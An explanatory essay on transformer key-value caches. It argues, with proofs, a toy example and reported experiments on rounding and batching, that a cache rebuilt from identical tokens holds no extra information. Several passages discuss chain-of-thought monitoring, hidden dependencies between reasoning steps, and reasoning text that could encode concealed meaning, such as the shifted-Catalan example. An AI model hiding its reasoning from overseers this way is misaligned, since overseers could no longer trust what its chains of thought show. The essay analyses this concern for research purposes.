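# Why a key-value cache rebuilt from identical tokens holds no extra information

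## What is a key-value cache, and what is claimed about it?

A key-value cache stores some of the intermediate values that a language model calculates as it processes text, so that the computer does not have to calculate them again for the next word. The transformer, the standard kind of neural network behind large language models, takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Some researchers call the cache a hidden memory that lasts from word to word and that no reader sees. Others say that it contains only what the text and the model's weights (the numbers fixed during training) already determine. These descriptions seem to conflict, and the disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to understand a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer.

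### One token through the model

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta's Llama 3.1, for instance, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the usual design, the decoder-only transformer, in *Speech and Language Processing*. It works from left to right, so the calculation at any position can use the token there and the tokens before it, but not the ones after.

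The blog explainer *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, uses the example text "Fido is a". When the model reaches the token "a", it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), in a table learned in training. It also has to mark the token's position in the sequence. The simplest way is to add a second vector for the position, though many designs bring the position in later, during attention. The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Small models have about 12 layers. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 126, and its residual stream is 16,384 numbers wide. Researchers call any vector that the model computes along the way an activation.

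So far the vector reflects only the word "a" and its position, and almost anything can follow "a". What makes "dog" likely is "Fido", two positions back. Attention is the step that brings it in, and it is the only step at which anything passes from one position to another. In each layer the model takes the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$, rescales it, and multiplies it by three learned matrices:

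$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The model compares the query at the current position with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the value vectors:

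$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A key therefore helps determine how much an earlier position counts, and a value determines what that position contributes. If the key at "Fido" matches the query at "a" well, the value vector from "Fido" will dominate the average. Each layer runs several of these heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their combined output to the residual stream at "a".

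Next, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its output to the stream too. The next layer repeats both steps with its own weights. As nostalgebraist points out, keys and values in the first layer reflect single words in isolation, while those in later layers also draw on what attention has gathered from the text so far. In a later layer, the value vector at "a" could already encode that the sentence is about a dog, even though the word "dog" hasn't appeared yet.

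After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. It appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process with the longer sequence. In the standard design, this draw is the only deliberate randomness, and its outcome is the token added to the text.

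### Why the software stores keys and values

After "dog" is added to the sequence, attention at its position uses the keys and values of "Fido", "is" and "a" at every layer. The cache leaves out queries because each one is used only at its own position. The model has already computed these keys and values, and they haven't changed, because a later token cannot affect an earlier position. Recomputing them would waste time, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so the software keeps them in memory and adds a new key and value at each layer for every new token.

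The cache speeds up text generation. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) reports that the computation per step is proportional to the square of the sequence length without a cache and to the length itself with one. Doubling the text therefore quadruples the computation for the next token without a cache, but only doubles it with one.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) separates prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, from decoding, in which it generates the reply one token at a time. Both phases add keys and values to the cache, and neither changes the weights. A service may also keep the entries for a repeated prompt and reuse them across requests. It doesn't have to keep any entries, because the software can always rebuild the cache by discarding the stored keys and values and recomputing them from the token sequence. *information flow in transformers* mentions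 this as the worse way to generate text, because the software would have to reprocess the whole sequence for each new token.

The entries are bulky. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work out the figure for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google with 4 billion weights. It has 34 layers, each layer keeps 4 keys and 4 values per token, each of those vectors has 256 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

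$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes} \approx 136 \text{ KB per token}$$

In their test, a conversation of 20 turns brought the cache to 103 MB.

### Why the cache looks like a private memory

Three bytes are more than enough to record which of 128,000 possible tokens is at a given position. Gemma's cache uses over 46,000 times as many bytes for the same position. Byte counts measure storage, not information, but such a large difference makes it natural to suspect that the cache holds a good deal that the text leaves out.

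The cache also stays available to the model as the reply grows, though the user never sees it. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *Epiphany-Aware KV Cache Eviction Without the Attention Matrix*, observe that some models now write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, and that the cache has become a bottleneck in running them. At Gemma's rate, 20,000 tokens would take up about 2.8 GB if every layer kept every entry. But 29 of Gemma's 34 layers attend only to a recent window, so the software can drop their older entries.

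Some researchers call the cache a memory. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls it a "state" in the engineering sense, and shows that the current cache and the incoming token together determine the next cache, without the older tokens. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, a conversation whose first turn they had fixed in advance. While the model built its cache for that turn, they added a vector for some concept, such as "death" or "programming", to the residual stream in the middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier activations, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection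 to 39.9% with one. Without such a document, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference must have travelled through the cache. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the post that presents the paper, that transformers are "stateful within a conversation" and that the cache works as a persistent hidden state. Their experiment shows that a cache can carry a concept the text never mentions, but they put the concept there by adding a vector during the computation. If they had rebuilt the cache from the same tokens without that vector, the concept would have disappeared. They also grant that recomputing an ordinary cache makes no difference to the model when it generates the next token, so their position is closer to the opposing one than the phrase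 "hidden state" suggests.

The suspicion of a private memory becomes pressing with chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This text can improve what the model does next. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, tidy a small file system in which background events kept locking and unlocking files. When the model acted at once, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. They point out that a piece of reasoning can carry out a computation that the next action needs, leave notes for later decisions, or merely describe a decision without causing it.

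Several research groups want to monitor models by reading their chains of thought, and for that purpose it matters how one step leads to the next. Suppose that a model has in effect settled on an answer by its third step and says nothing about it, and that steps four to ten then follow from that unwritten conclusion. A person who reads the chain would see ten sensible steps and miss what connects them. Such a link is a hidden dependency, a causal influence of one reasoning step on a later one that a human reader cannot see in the text. A large and invisible store that lasts through the whole reply looks like the obvious place for it. (It need not last longer than the reply. The default chat format of Qwen3 removes earlier reasoning from the prompt before the next turn, Mouseli and Moayedi note, so the model then continues from a sequence that no longer contains it.)

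### The claim that the tokens carry everything

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, take the opposite view. They treat one run of the model as a function $M$ that takes a sequence of tokens and returns one more token. If $S_0$ is the user's input and $\oplus$ means "followed by", then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

If $S_0$ is "Fido is a" and $M(S_0)$ is "dog", the next input $S_1$ is "Fido is a dog", and so on until the answer is complete. $M$ is a pure function, meaning its output depends only on its input. Random sampling could give different outputs for the same input, so Levy and colleagues count the random seed as part of the input.

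On this description, only the tokens pass from one cycle to the next. The activations exist within a cycle, and the next cycle recreates them exactly. The paper mentions the cache only in a parenthesis, stating that it spares the model that work but "does not carry information beyond what would be recomputed from the tokens". The paper does not prove this, although the left-to-right design makes a proof short.

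They compare this to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was on first entering the room. Within each interval, the person can read the board and add a single word. The person would write down intermediate results, but might do several sums mentally and record only the last. The person might also use abbreviations or apparent gibberish that nobody else would understand on reading the board. An outsider who reads it as ordinary text could easily misunderstand it.

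The whiteboard analogy illustrates the recursion well, but it omits the transformer's continued access to intermediate results it has not written down. In each new cycle, the transformer recomputes these results for all the earlier positions or fetches them from the cache, whereas the person loses every mental sum that did not reach the board. To match the model, the person would have to begin each interval by exactly repeating every calculation from all the earlier intervals before starting on the next word. Levy and colleagues make this point in their formal account, but a reader who remembers only the whiteboard will think that whatever the model does not write down is lost.

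Their other example concerns how to read the board. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each one follows from all those before it:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

so that $42 = 1 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 14 \cdot 1$. Imagine a function that takes the list so far and appends the next term. It needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, yet nobody would call those five numbers an explanation of how it got there, since the multiplying and adding appear nowhere in the list. A different function could compute two terms at each call and write only the second, reaching 42 in three calls with fewer numbers on show. (The paper prints the intermediate values of this version as 1, 2, 5, but writing every second term gives 1, 5, 42.)

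The function could instead store every term with 10 added. At each call it subtracts 10 from all the numbers in the list, computes the next term, adds 10 and writes the result. The list is then 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and at the end the function subtracts 10 from the last entry and reports 42. It works as well as before, but a person who took the numbers literally would misread every term. Levy and colleagues suggest that the same could hold for prose, so that a sentence like "I need to reconsider this approach" might be a code for something unrelated.

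That is an argument about what is possible. Somebody designed the shift into the Catalan function, and experiments are needed to find out whether a language model learns anything similar in training. Levy and colleagues themselves give a reason it might not, which is that a model trained on vast amounts of ordinary language may be biased towards using words with their ordinary meaning.

One could go further than they do and argue that the text contains a hidden code. If only tokens pass from one cycle to the next, and people still cannot see in the text why one step led to another, then the missing link must lie in word choices that the model can use but people cannot interpret. This argument depends on whether the same tokens always produce the same cache. If they do, it also depends on whether every hidden dependency must then be in the wording, given that each cycle can also use the unwritten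 calculations of earlier cycles.

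## Why do identical tokens rebuild the same cache?

Identical tokens rebuild the same cache because every number in it comes from a fixed calculation on the tokens. Magarshak (2026) gives a short proof of this as a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*. Each operation in the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A longer, layer-by-layer proof also shows which entries depend on which tokens and what would have to change for the claim to fail.

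### The proof, one layer at a time

Call the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $x_i^{(0)}$ be the vector that enters the first layer. We can prove by induction on $\ell$, starting from $\ell = 0$, that with fixed weights $x_i^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$.

Before the first layer, the residual vector is the embedding table's row for $t_i$, plus a position vector in models that add one. The table is fixed, so this vector depends only on the token and its position.

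Now suppose that the claim holds for layer $\ell - 1$. Layer $\ell$ begins by rescaling each residual vector, using that vector's own entries and some fixed weights. Write $\bar{x}_j$ for the rescaled vector at position $j$. For a single attention head, the keys and values in the usual modern design, which Qasim and colleagues write out in full, are

$$k_j^{(\ell)} = \bar{x}_j W^K_\ell R_j, \qquad v_j^{(\ell)} = \bar{x}_j W^V_\ell$$

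Many current models use the matrix $R_j$ to encode position. It rotates successive pairs of numbers in the key, turning pair $m$ by the angle $j\,b^{-2m/d_k}$, where $b$ is a constant, typically 10,000. These models rotate the query in the same way but do not rotate the value. The rotation depends only on $j$, and $\bar{x}_j$ depends only on $t_1, \dots, t_j$, so the key and the value at $j$ depend only on those tokens.

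Attention at position $i$ then averages the values from positions 1 to $i$. The layer adds the result to the residual stream, and after it the output of the feed-forward network:

$$y_i = x_i^{(\ell-1)} + \Big(\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j^{(\ell)}\Big) W^O_\ell, \qquad x_i^{(\ell)} = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell\big(\mathrm{norm}(y_i)\big)$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are computed from the query at $i$ and the keys at positions up to $i$. Everything on the right-hand side therefore depends only on $t_1, \dots, t_i$, and so does $x_i^{(\ell)}$. The same is true of a layer with many heads, which computes one such average per head. Since the claim holds for the embeddings, it holds at every layer by induction. The cache consists of the keys and values computed at each layer, so its entry for position $j$ is a function of $t_1, \dots, t_j$ at every layer.

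Fixed weights are enough to guarantee that two runs on the same complete sequence give the same numbers, but not that a rebuilt cache matches one that grew a token at a time. The model computed the original entries at position 3 before position 4 existed, while a rebuild can process all the tokens together. The results still agree because the attention sum for position $i$ stops at $j = i$, so later tokens don't affect it.

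Software enforces that limit with a causal mask, which sets the score between a position and any later one to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* works through the whole matrix calculation and shows that appending a token adds one row to each layer's matrix of residual vectors and leaves the rows above unchanged. *Prompt Cache* (2023) gives the same reason for why caching does not affect accuracy in left-to-right models.

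### A two-token example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, with embeddings A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). It has no position vectors, rescaling or feed-forward step. The key, value and output matrices are all the identity, so each key and value is a copy of the residual vector. Attention gives equal weight to every visible position, as it would if the query matrix were all zeros.

In the sequence "A B", B attends to both tokens. The average of A's vector (1, 0) and B's vector (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and adding B's vector gives (0.5, 1.5). If B is the only token, it attends only to itself, so the average is (0, 1) and the sum is (0, 2). In each case, the second layer uses the sum as B's key and value.

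| Sequence | Cache entries in layer 1 | Cache entries in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | B: (0, 1) | B: (0, 2) |
| A B | A: (1, 0); B: (0, 1) | A: (2, 0); B: (0.5, 1.5) |
| A B A | A: (1, 0); B: (0, 1); A: (1, 0) | A: (2, 0); B: (0.5, 1.5); A: (1.67, 0.33) |

In layer 1, B's entry is (0, 1) whatever comes before it. In layer 2, the entry depends on the whole prefix, so someone who knew only that the token was B could not tell whether the layer 2 entry was (0.5, 1.5) or (0, 2). In that limited sense, the entry contains more information than the token alone. But someone who knew the sequence "A B" could calculate the entry by hand. If the software deletes every entry and runs "A B" again, it will get (0.5, 1.5) every time.

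Adding another A at the end doesn't change B's entry. If attention ran in both directions, B would average over all three positions, and its vector after the first layer would change to (0, 1) + (0.67, 0.33) = (0.67, 1.33). Such a model would have to recompute its old entries whenever the text grew.

### Where chance comes in

Chatbots often give different replies to the same prompt, which seems hard to square with a fixed calculation. But the random draw only picks the next token, and the formula for one step of generation in *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) leaves no room for it to do anything else. If $C_t$ is the cache after token $x_t$, and $o_t$ is the final-layer vector from which the model calculates probabilities for the next token, then

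$$(C_t, o_t) = f(C_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The next step takes the cache $C_t$ and the new token $x_{t+1}$ as input, but not $o_t$, the probabilities, or the random number used to sample the token. Since the first step starts from an empty cache and each step's only new input is one token, the cache after any number of steps can depend only on the tokens. This is a second proof, by induction over token positions instead of layers.

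Suppose the toy model has processed "A B" and the draw picks A as the next token. The software looks up A in the embedding table and finds (1, 0), and the second-layer entry for position 3 ends up as (1.67, 0.33). If a person had pasted in A instead, the lookup and the entry would have been the same, so the cache doesn't record whether a token was drawn or pasted. A higher sampling temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely to come up, can affect the cache only by changing which token the draw picks. As Magarshak puts it, all the randomness in the cache comes from randomness in the token sequence.

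The tokens have to match exactly, and so does everything before them. If someone pastes a model's reply into a chat window as their own message, the special tokens around it, such as those that mark whose turn it is, will usually be different, and so will the cache entries.

A trained model may also process an unlikely token differently from a likely one. The upper layers at one position hold much of the model's prediction for the next token, and later positions can attend to them, so the model could in principle detect that a token was unlikely. But that signal also follows from the tokens and the weights, so it would be the same whether the model sampled the token or a person typed it.

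### What has to stay the same

The proof treats everything except the tokens as fixed, so it fails wherever something else changes between the original run and the rebuild. The practical side of this comes out in a proposal by Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*. Many AI agents read the same popular documents, and each of them computes the same cache from scratch. Zhang suggests that a publisher compute it once and that everyone else pay to load it. That works only if the loaded cache is the one the buyer's own model would have produced, which requires the following to match:

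- The weights, including any adapter (a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model). Zhang's software saves the model's name and number format with each cache and refuses to load it if either differs.
- The full prefix, meaning every token the model has processed, in order, including system prompts, hidden reasoning and special tokens. If the software removed some of the context along the way, the remaining text may not be enough.
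- The position numbers. After a saved document of 3,774 tokens, numbered from 0, the next token must get number 3,774. If the numbering starts again from 0, the rotations no longer match and the output diverges.
- The attention mask, which must let new tokens see the entire saved context and must hide the same positions as before.
- Inputs other than text. An image enters the model as vectors that don't come from the token table, so a placeholder token for "image here" doesn't determine the entries that follow. The rebuild needs the same image.
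- The absence of interventions. Nobody may add a vector to the residual stream or edit the cache in one run and not in the other.

The computation inside the layers must also not be random. Magarshak's lemma assumes that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, is inactive when the model generates text, as is standard.

Of these conditions, the full prefix is probably the easiest to overlook. If a buyer loads the caches of two documents that a publisher processed separately, one after the other, the second document's entries will come from a run that didn't include the first. In the toy model, joining a cache for "A" to a cache for "B" gives B the second-layer entry (0, 2), while the cache for "A B" has (0.5, 1.5). Zhang therefore limits the scheme to a document at the start of the context. Zhang notes that some systems do join separate pieces, but they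 recompute a fraction of the tokens to restore the missing connections and accept some loss of accuracy.

### Tests on real models

A proof about formulas still has to be checked against actual software. Zhang saved a cache from Qwen3-4B, loaded it and continued the text, always taking the most probable next token. All 24 tokens matched those from a run that processed the whole context from scratch. In a separate check, the next-token scores from the two methods differed by at most 0.02, which Zhang attributes to rounding.

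Processing a context of 3,774 tokens again took 14.7 seconds, while one step with the stored cache took 0.3 seconds. Zhang accepts that the cache holds no information beyond the text, but answers that the buyer is paying to skip the computation.

Qasim and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on six models from four families, with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. Their results bear on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the residual stream, the vectors entering a layer, is enough to compute that layer's keys and values. The second is that the tokens determine the cache.

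Researchers tested whether the cache follows from the residual stream by recording both during the same run, recomputing the keys and values from the residual vectors, and comparing them with the cached ones. The largest difference was exactly zero in every layer with full attention. The result was the same across number formats and, on two of the models, for sequences of 16 to 256 tokens. It mainly confirms that the software works as expected, because caching and recomputing apply the same operations to the same vectors.

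Qasim and colleagues' test also doesn't show where the residual vector came from. If an injection like those in *Latent Introspection* altered the residual stream, keys and values computed from it would still pass the test with zero error, but nobody could rebuild them from the tokens alone.

One of their experiments shows that one claim can hold without the other. They gave SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six models, the question "What language is spoken in France?" At a single layer, they replaced the residual vectors with those from "What is the capital of Australia?" and let the calculation continue. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", and its next-token probabilities were exactly those of the Australian question. The answer was now determined by the residual stream rather than the prompt's tokens. Without an intervention, the tokens determine the residual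 stream, so both claims hold.

Qasim and colleagues used a simpler test to check whether the cache follows from the tokens. They asked each model to explain why the sky is blue and generated 30 tokens in two ways, again taking the most probable token each time. One run used the cache, and the other reprocessed the entire sequence at every step without one. Each of the six models produced the same 30 tokens both times, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

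This evidence is direct but limited to one prompt and 30 tokens per model, and a comparison of chosen tokens would miss any difference too small to change the top choice. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the proof. The test suggests that the software doesn't keep some further state, absent from the formulas, that has a large effect on the output.

Gemma 3-4B passed the 30-token test, but in its 29 layers that attend only to a recent window, the keys recomputed from the residual stream did not match the cached ones, although the values did. When Qasim and colleagues ran Gemma from residual vectors without a cache, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. We might see results like these if the cache contained information that the residual stream lacked.

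Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AnchorKV* that Gemma's window layers rotate their keys with a different constant from the other layers, and that once the window has moved on, a token's position number can't be recovered from its residual vector alone. When they also stored that number, which takes four bytes per token, the keys matched exactly in every layer of two Gemma models, including on a 1,498-token text that exceeded the 1,024-token window. Rebuilding from the tokens already supplies the positions, which is why Gemma passed the 30-token test.

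Li and colleagues also extended the comparison to larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, they again found a difference of exactly zero. Three of the four authors had worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent replication.

### Is one residual vector per token enough?

Qasim and colleagues conclude from their results that software could store residual vectors in place of keys and values. They state that a single vector per token serves all the layers. For Gemma 3-4B, this would take 5 KB per token, compared with 136 KB for the key-value cache.

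That doesn't follow directly from their formulas. The formula for layer 20's keys uses the residual vector that enters layer 20, and each layer changes the vector. In the toy model, B enters the first layer as (0, 1). Reusing that vector for B's entry in the second layer would give (0, 1) instead of the correct (0.5, 1.5). The correct entry also depends on A, so it can't be computed from B's vector alone.

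Li and colleagues show that to rebuild the keys and values correctly, the software has to save the vectors at the input to the first layer for every token in the prefix, then run them all through the layers again and collect the keys and values at each one. They call this replay. They also tested nine models without replay, using texts of 256 and 4,096 tokens and two storage settings for each. Using the stored vectors directly gave wrong entries in all 34 cases where the test applied. (The other two cases involved a model that already had a stored vector at every layer, so there was nothing to replay.) With replay, the rebuilt keys and values were bit-for-bit identical to the originals in all 262 layers of the nine models.

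Replay need not be as slow as it sounds. If the software restores each layer of a 24-layer model separately, starting from the bottom every time, it has to run 276 layers in total. If it goes up once and collects the keys and values as it passes, it runs 23. (The top layer's keys and values depend only on what enters that layer, so the software can skip the rest of it.)

The layer at which the software saves the vector matters. A vector saved at the input to layer 20 gives the entries of layer 20 and, after replay, of the layers above. Replay only goes upwards, so it can't give the entries of layers 1 to 19, which are also needed to process the next token. The "Canberra" experiment worked at every layer because it concerned only the prediction of the next token. To continue the Australian answer for a whole paragraph, the model would also need lower-layer entries that match the Australian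 question. Saving a vector at every layer avoids replay, but on many models it takes more memory than the cache it replaces. Llama 3.1-8B would need 256 KB per token for the vectors, compared with 128 KB for keys and values. Li and colleagues therefore save a vector every few layers and replay the layers in between.

At the input to the first layer, however, the residual vector is only the token's row in the embedding table, plus a position vector in some designs, so anyone who has the token can look it up. For ordinary text, saving one vector per token stores the same information as saving the token itself, but takes 5,120 bytes in Gemma's case instead of three. Replay is therefore the same calculation as rebuilding the cache. Qasim and colleagues are right that one vector per token can be enough for all the layers, because the tokens alone are enough.

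## When does a rebuilt cache differ from the original?

A rebuilt cache can differ from the original for three reasons. The computer may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently, the rebuild may leave out tokens that the original run processed, or someone may have altered the model's activations. Rounding can change the cache even when all the conditions in the previous section hold, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

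### Rounding

Language models usually run in 16-bit number formats. FP16 keeps about three significant digits, while BF16 keeps slightly more than two but covers a wider range. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number that the format can store, so the order of additions matters. Between 256 and 512, for example, BF16 can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives exactly 257, which is halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

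A model generating text with a cache processes one position at a time. A rebuild often puts the whole text through each layer in one pass, as in prefill. Each cache entry depends on many thousands of additions, and the graphics processor groups them differently in the two cases. The two procedures are mathematically the same, but their results can round to different numbers.

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with a cache to generation that reprocessed the whole sequence for every new token. It tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on 700 school mathematics problems, with five random seeds and three ways of choosing the next token. This gave 31,500 pairs of FP16 runs, with each run up to 128 tokens long. The two texts in every pair differed at some point, even when the software always chose the most probable token.

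To test whether rounding was the cause, they ran 600 problems per model for 32 tokens in FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits. They measured the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The average divergence was between 0.11 and 0.12 in FP16 and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. The two procedures chose different tokens about 1% of the time in FP16 and never in the FP32 runs.

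Chodavarapu and Xu describe this as a reduction of more than eight orders of magnitude. They get that figure by comparing the FP32 runs with the main experiment, where the average divergence was above 10. Compared with the matching FP16 runs, FP32 reduces the divergence by a factor of four to five million, or just under seven orders of magnitude.

The main experiment is also harder to interpret than the matched FP16 and FP32 runs, which are better evidence. Once two runs have chosen different tokens, every later comparison is between predictions for different texts, which raises the average. Most pairs already differed at the first generated token. In Mistral, the vectors from the two procedures were almost perpendicular after one layer (their cosine similarity was 0.015, where 1 means the same direction). Chodavarapu and Xu put the rounding error of a typical sum at 0.036%, which seems far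 too small to have this effect so early, so some other difference between the procedures probably contributed.

In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on a 14-billion-weight model derived from Qwen2.5. The model writes three separate attempts at a problem, merges them and then answers. For each of 200 difficult science questions, Lorup kept the cache the model built while writing its attempts, built a second cache by putting identical tokens through the model in one pass, and let the model continue from each. Repeating either procedure gave identical results, so any difference between the two procedures was not random variation between runs.

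In BF16, the two caches differed on all 200 questions. The most probable next token was still the same every time, and the continuations typically diverged only after 88 more tokens. Eventually 166 of the 200 continuations differed, 49 gave a different answer, and 20 changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Lorup repeated the comparison in FP32 with the same 200 token sequences. The caches still differed, but the typical relative difference fell from 1.2% to about 0.0004%, and every continuation was the same.

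These results do not show whether the small differences in the cache caused the different continuations. Chodavarapu and Xu inferred that they did, because replacing vectors in the residual stream failed to bring the two runs together, and suggested changing the cache directly as the next step. Lorup did this with a cache transplant, which puts cache entries from one run into another to test whether they determine the output. Lorup picked 24 of the diverging cases, swapped the keys and values in all 48 layers, and changed nothing else. In all 24 cases and in both directions, the continuation switched to that of the run that supplied the cache.

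Lorup had chosen those 24 cases because they were known to diverge. A second test, on a later version of the model, used 48 token sequences chosen without looking at their outcomes. The continuations diverged in 43 of them, and in all 43 the text followed the transplanted cache. When the two procedures already gave the same text, a transplant never changed it, though there were only 13 such cases across both tests. Rounding differences in a cache can therefore determine what a model writes.

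### Why other tests found exact matches

The previous section described several tests in which a rebuilt cache, or text generated without a cache, matched the original. Those tests seem to contradict the results in this section, but the two sets of tests recomputed different things.

| Test | How the rebuild worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qasim and colleagues, one layer at a time | Applied the same operations to recorded residual vectors | No difference at all in layers with full attention |
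| Lorup, token by token in BF16 | Processed the tokens singly, as in the original run | All 12 caches identical to the last bit |
| Lorup, one pass in BF16 | Processed all the tokens together | All 200 caches different, 166 continuations different |
| Lorup, one pass in FP32 | Processed all the tokens together | All 200 caches slightly different, no continuation different |
| Qasim and colleagues, generated text | Reprocessed the whole sequence at each step | Same 30 tokens on one prompt in six models |
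| Zhang, saved document | Reprocessed the whole context | Same 24 tokens, with scores up to 0.02 apart |

The bit-for-bit matches come from rebuilds that repeated the original operations in the original order. Lorup's token-by-token rebuild is the clearest case, because it used the same software, hardware and number format as the one-pass rebuild. For 12 sequences of 1,463 to 4,642 tokens, it recovered the original cache exactly at all 48 layers from the tokens alone. This supports the proof more directly than a comparison of output text would.

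The comparisons of generated text by Zhang and by Qasim and colleagues stopped after 24 or 30 tokens. In Lorup's experiment, half of the continuations that diverged were identical for at least the first 88 tokens, so such short tests could easily miss a rounding difference.

The distinction matters to researchers who save a model's reasoning and later restart it from the middle. Lorup's project did this to find which stage of reasoning limited the model's performance, but its conclusion no longer held once the restarted runs turned out to differ from the original ones. A restart can give the same result every time and still differ from the original run.

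### Other people's requests

A commercial service usually processes several users' requests in one batch, whose size changes with demand. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the company Thinking Machines Lab concludes that these changes in batch size are the main reason the same prompt can give different outputs even when the software makes no random draw. The company rejects a common explanation, that parallel parts of a processor finish in an unpredictable order, because the usual calculation rarely includes operations for which that order would matter.

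The difference again comes from the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits a long sum into blocks, whose number and size depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines for rescaling, matrix multiplication and attention that split the sums the same way at every batch size. LMSYS built on them in SGLang, a system for running language models.

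Such software can make a rebuilt run agree with the original. Lorup describes an experiment by Matteson in which resuming from a saved cache and processing the text again gave different results until a batch-invariant mode made every recorded measurement the same. But when Lorup tried the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another such system, on the standard Qwen2.5-14B, processing a prompt in a batch of two instead of alone still changed the text for 3 of 10 prompts. vLLM's developers describe the mode as a beta feature.

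A cache on a busy server can depend on how many other people were using the server at the time. When it does, the tokens and weights don't determine every bit of the cache.

### Do rounding differences carry content?

Levy and colleagues treat the random seed as part of the model's input, and one can treat the arithmetic in the same way. Let $e$ stand for everything about how the computer carried out the calculation, including the number format, the hardware, the batch size and whether it processed the tokens together or singly. Then the cache after $n$ tokens is

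$$C_n = f(t_1, \dots, t_n;\, e)$$

With $e$ fixed, the same tokens give the same cache. Any information in the cache beyond the tokens and weights must therefore be about $e$. Someone inspecting the exact bits might be able to infer that the server was busy or used a certain type of processor. They would learn nothing more about the answer to a mathematics problem, because neither the load nor the processor depends on the answer.

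In odd cases, rounding differences could carry information that isn't in the tokens. If a service put paying customers on newer hardware, the rounding might indicate who was paying, even if the conversation never mentioned it. But this information would come from how the service assigned its machines, not from the model's reasoning.

If the original cache held progress on the problem that a rebuild loses, the model should do better when it continues from the original. Lorup found that the BF16 model answered 93 questions correctly from the original cache and 95 from the rebuilt one. It got nine questions right only with the original and eleven only with the rebuild. These results give no sign of a loss, though a small one is possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.5 points in favour of the original to 5.5 in favour of the rebuild.

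Chodavarapu and Xu found higher accuracy with a cache in eight of their nine conditions, but the models solved only 1.1% to 6.6% of the problems, partly because the 128-token limit could cut them off before they finished. Chodavarapu and Xu present the result as a sign of bias between the two procedures, not a measure of reasoning ability. Given the other oddities in that experiment, the result is weak evidence that rounding helps and no evidence that the cache stores something specific about each problem.

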